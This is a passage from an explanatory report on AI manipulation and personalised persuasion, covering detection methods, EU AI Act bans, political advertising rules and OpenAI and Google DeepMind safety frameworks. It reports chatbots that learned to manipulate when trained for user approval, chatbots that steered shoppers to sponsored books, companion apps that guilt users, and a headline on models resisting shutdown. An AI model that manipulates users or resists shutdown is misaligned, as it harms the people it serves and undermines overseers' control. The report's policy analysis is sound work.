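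| Matched-user audit | The ability to pose as many users, or to edit stored profiles | Can catch it for any trait the auditor varies | Can catch it if the auditor knows which parts of the replies should stay the same |
| Probe | The persuader's internal activity | Shows what the persuader has inferred, but not whether it uses it | Can follow the inference from turn to turn |
| ℵ-IPOMDP | Repeated dealings with results the target can measure | Notices only unusual behaviour or poor results | Notices only unusual behaviour or poor results |

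A company that runs a chatbot could combine a classifier, an audit and probes. For example, it could use probes to find out which traits the chatbot registers, then vary those traits in an audit. An outside researcher can usually run only the classifier and a limited audit. The target of a single email from a fraudster has only the email, so checking its claims with someone the fraudster doesn't control may be more useful than working out whether it was tailored.

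## Laws and company rules on manipulative targeting

Rules against manipulative targeting can restrict the data a persuader holds, what the persuader infers from it, the message, or the resulting harm. Current rules differ in which of these they cover.

| Rule | In force since | Applies to | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | February 2025 | Message and outcome | Bans AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways likely to cause significant harm |
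| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | February 2025 | Message and outcome | Bans AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | October 2025 (in full) | Data and inference | Limits the use of personal data to target online political advertising |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Inference | Let users delete the labels a company has attached to them |
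| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Message | Makes some chatbots disclose that they are AI |

### The EU's bans on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These are not enough for a breach on their own. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, the conditions are cumulative, so a regulator has to prove all of them:

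1. The AI system used one of these techniques.
2. The aim or the effect was to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This caused significant harm to them or to someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

Suppose the hospital charity replaces its volunteer with a chatbot, which misleads the professor about where the money goes and gets ten pounds. This may meet the first three conditions, but it doesn't meet the fourth, because losing ten pounds is not significant harm. If the chatbot persuaded the professor to hand over their life savings, it would meet the fourth condition too.

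The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cover physical, psychological and financial harm. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be undone. Under recital 29 of the AI Act, harm can also build up over time. This matters for companion apps that make users feel guilty about saying goodbye, because a year of such messages may cause significant harm even though a single one is trivial.

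The third condition is hard to prove for any one person, because nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise, but a randomised comparison can help. In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with 26.8% when it listed the same kind of books first but described them neutrally. So at least 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot would probably have chosen differently with the neutral one. A court could therefore conclude that persuasion more likely than not made the difference for a given buyer, but the purchase would still fail the harm test because the book cost only $7.40.

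Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems requires intent. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's guidelines require the company that makes or uses a purposefully manipulative system to intend significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The Act's wording favours the second reading. Article 5 covers effects as well as aims, and under recital 29 a company need not intend the harm. In one of the guidelines' examples, a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads them into dangerous exercise breaks the ban even if its maker never intended this. If intent were required, a company could escape the ban whenever its chatbot learned to manipulate by itself, as Williams and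 colleagues' chatbots did when trained to win users' approval.

Article 5(1)(b) applies even without a manipulative technique, as long as the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation such as extreme poverty, and the other effects and the significant harm follow. Grief, loneliness and low self-esteem aren't on the list. A chatbot that put extra pressure on widowed users would therefore usually be prohibited only if it met the conditions of the first ban, unless the users' age or poverty brought it under the second.

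The guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). National authorities enforce the bans. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It is still unclear how strictly authorities will interpret "significant harm", because law firms' guides such as DLA Piper (2025) illustrate the bans with the Commission's hypothetical examples instead of decided cases.

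Regulators can act against a chatbot's maker more easily under data protection law than under laws on manipulation, because they don't have to prove manipulation. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective way to check their ages.

### Political advertising in the EU

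Regulation 2024/900 limits what a campaign can do before anyone writes a message. The conditions for targeting online political advertisements, as listed in MEMO 98's *Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, include the following:

- The campaign must have collected the personal data from the person it describes.
- That person must have given explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising.
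- The campaign can't build profiles from sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions.
- It can't use the data of people who are at least a year below voting age.

A regulator doesn't have to show that the advertisement misled, persuaded or harmed anyone. Cambridge Analytica's method would have failed the first two conditions, because most of the people whose data it used had never seen the quiz that collected it. Guessing a voter's politics from Facebook likes would probably fail the third. The regulation's recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2024/900*, list inferred data that reveal political opinions among the data used for targeting.

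Every political advertisement also needs a label. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains that the label must show who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser used targeting.

It is less clear how these rules apply to a campaign's chatbot. A voter who tells the chatbot that they oppose a new tax has supplied the data themselves, but the data is a political opinion. If answering that objection counts as profiling, the chatbot can't respond to what voters say they believe about politics. If it doesn't count, the regulation doesn't cover the kind of tailoring with the largest measured effects, though researchers haven't established how much of those effects comes from tailoring.

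Google responded to the regulation by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both cited legal uncertainty and operational difficulties. Parties therefore lost a way to show everyone the same advertisement, even though the regulation allows this. The platforms still carry unpaid political posts and use what they know about each user to decide who sees them.

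### Chatbots and conversation data elsewhere

American rules on manipulative chatbots come mainly from the states. California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An early draft also addressed rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people using an app, but legislators removed that part. In Tomaino's experiments, people who thought they were talking to an AI were easier to persuade, so disclosure may do little against manipulation. A Texas law that took effect at the same time forbids AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Unlike the EU's ban, it wouldn't cover a chatbot that did this without anyone intending it to.

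China's rules on recommendation algorithms come closest to regulating a company's model of the user. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to choose content for them. Deletion helps only if a company stores its guesses as labels, and a language model can adapt its reply to a whole conversation without producing any. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike chatbots, which would ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions.

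Few rules deal specifically with advertising based on what people tell a chatbot, but general data law can restrict it somewhat. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting advertisements by using sensitive data to profile people, or by profiling children. When Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements, it excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea.

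### Company thresholds

The AI Act also requires companies that make the most advanced models to assess large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and its definition includes "personalised targeting" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, so an assessor doesn't have to decide whether a model has intentions. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the mention of manipulation but called the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which signatories were still working out how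 to identify manipulation scenarios.

OpenAI treated persuasion as one of four main risks in the first version of its safety framework, from December 2023, but dropped the category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

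OpenAI didn't explain which criteria persuasion fails, but the last is the most obvious candidate. Opinions usually change slowly, and in the trial against expert persuaders most of the models' effect had faded within ten months. But an effect that lasts until polling day can change an election result that stands for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the risks it was studying for possible inclusion later.

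Manipulation has partly returned as a risk category at OpenAI because of European law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. The framework's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, and its definition leaves out the code's phrase about personalised targeting.

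Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later explained that as AI becomes part of everyday life, the company needs to know that people can't misuse it for harmful manipulation. It also presented the threshold alongside the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

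The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), counts only severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it. But the threshold is "exploratory", and the company can consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This comparison could soon matter, since a small open model matched a version of GPT-4o in the *Science* trial.

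Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model capable of manipulation, because manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. The evidence for this reasoning is mixed. Persuasive effects fade, but warnings about microtargeting removed only about a quarter of its advantage, and labels on sponsored books had no clear effect.

Neither testing before release nor monitoring afterwards is enough alone, since testers can't put a volunteer's savings at risk and a company can monitor only its own systems.

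OpenAI's framework may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it, mainly because of cybersecurity. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify its new model. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest it has published.

### What to restrict

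One approach, used in the EU's political advertising rules, is to restrict profiling whatever the message. According to a European Parliament summary, the aim is to protect voters from manipulation. If that is the only reason, the evidence for restricting profiling is weak, since using personal data increased persuasion by just 0.43 points in the largest trial. The case for restrictions is stronger when decisions depend on people's circumstances, as in Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment.

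Profiles also help a persuader choose whom to approach. Scammers used them to estimate how much money they could take from each victim. Trials that assign messages at random don't measure this advantage. Privacy is another reason to limit profiling, whether or not the profiles persuade anyone. But limits on stored profiles have little effect on a chatbot that can ask people what they want.

Another approach is to restrict manipulative or deceptive messages however the persuader produces them. El-Sayed and colleagues favour addressing the mechanisms of manipulation, such as exploiting someone's emotions, as well as the resulting harm. Experiments support focusing on the message more than on personal data, since the chatbots that steered shoppers to sponsored books had no profiles of them, and Gemini had none of the participants in the manipulation study. Banning only false statements would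 probably not make models much less persuasive, because false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, but fewer people would end up believing false things.

Rules against manipulative targeting are hard to enforce because reading single conversations isn't enough to detect violations. Investigators would need audits that compare similar users, and they would need the company's cooperation to examine stored profiles.

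A broad ban could also stop tailoring that helps people. The health adviser has to know that the student smokes and what they fear about quitting, and both facts are health information. A ban might cover dialogues like those that weakened belief in conspiracy theories, too. The AI Act allows for such uses. Recital 29 exempts lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising that complies with the law, and the Commission doesn't consider personalised advertising manipulative in itself.

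The small average benefit of personal data weakens this objection too. If adding a profile rarely makes a message more persuasive, forbidding profiles would rarely weaken health messages. Rules that prevented a chatbot from using what the person had just said would probably weaken them more.

A narrower rule could depend on why someone shared the information. European data protection law already limits the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they were collected for. Under such a rule, a health chatbot could use the student's fear of gaining weight to help them quit smoking, but the company couldn't use the same conversation to sell them diet pills.
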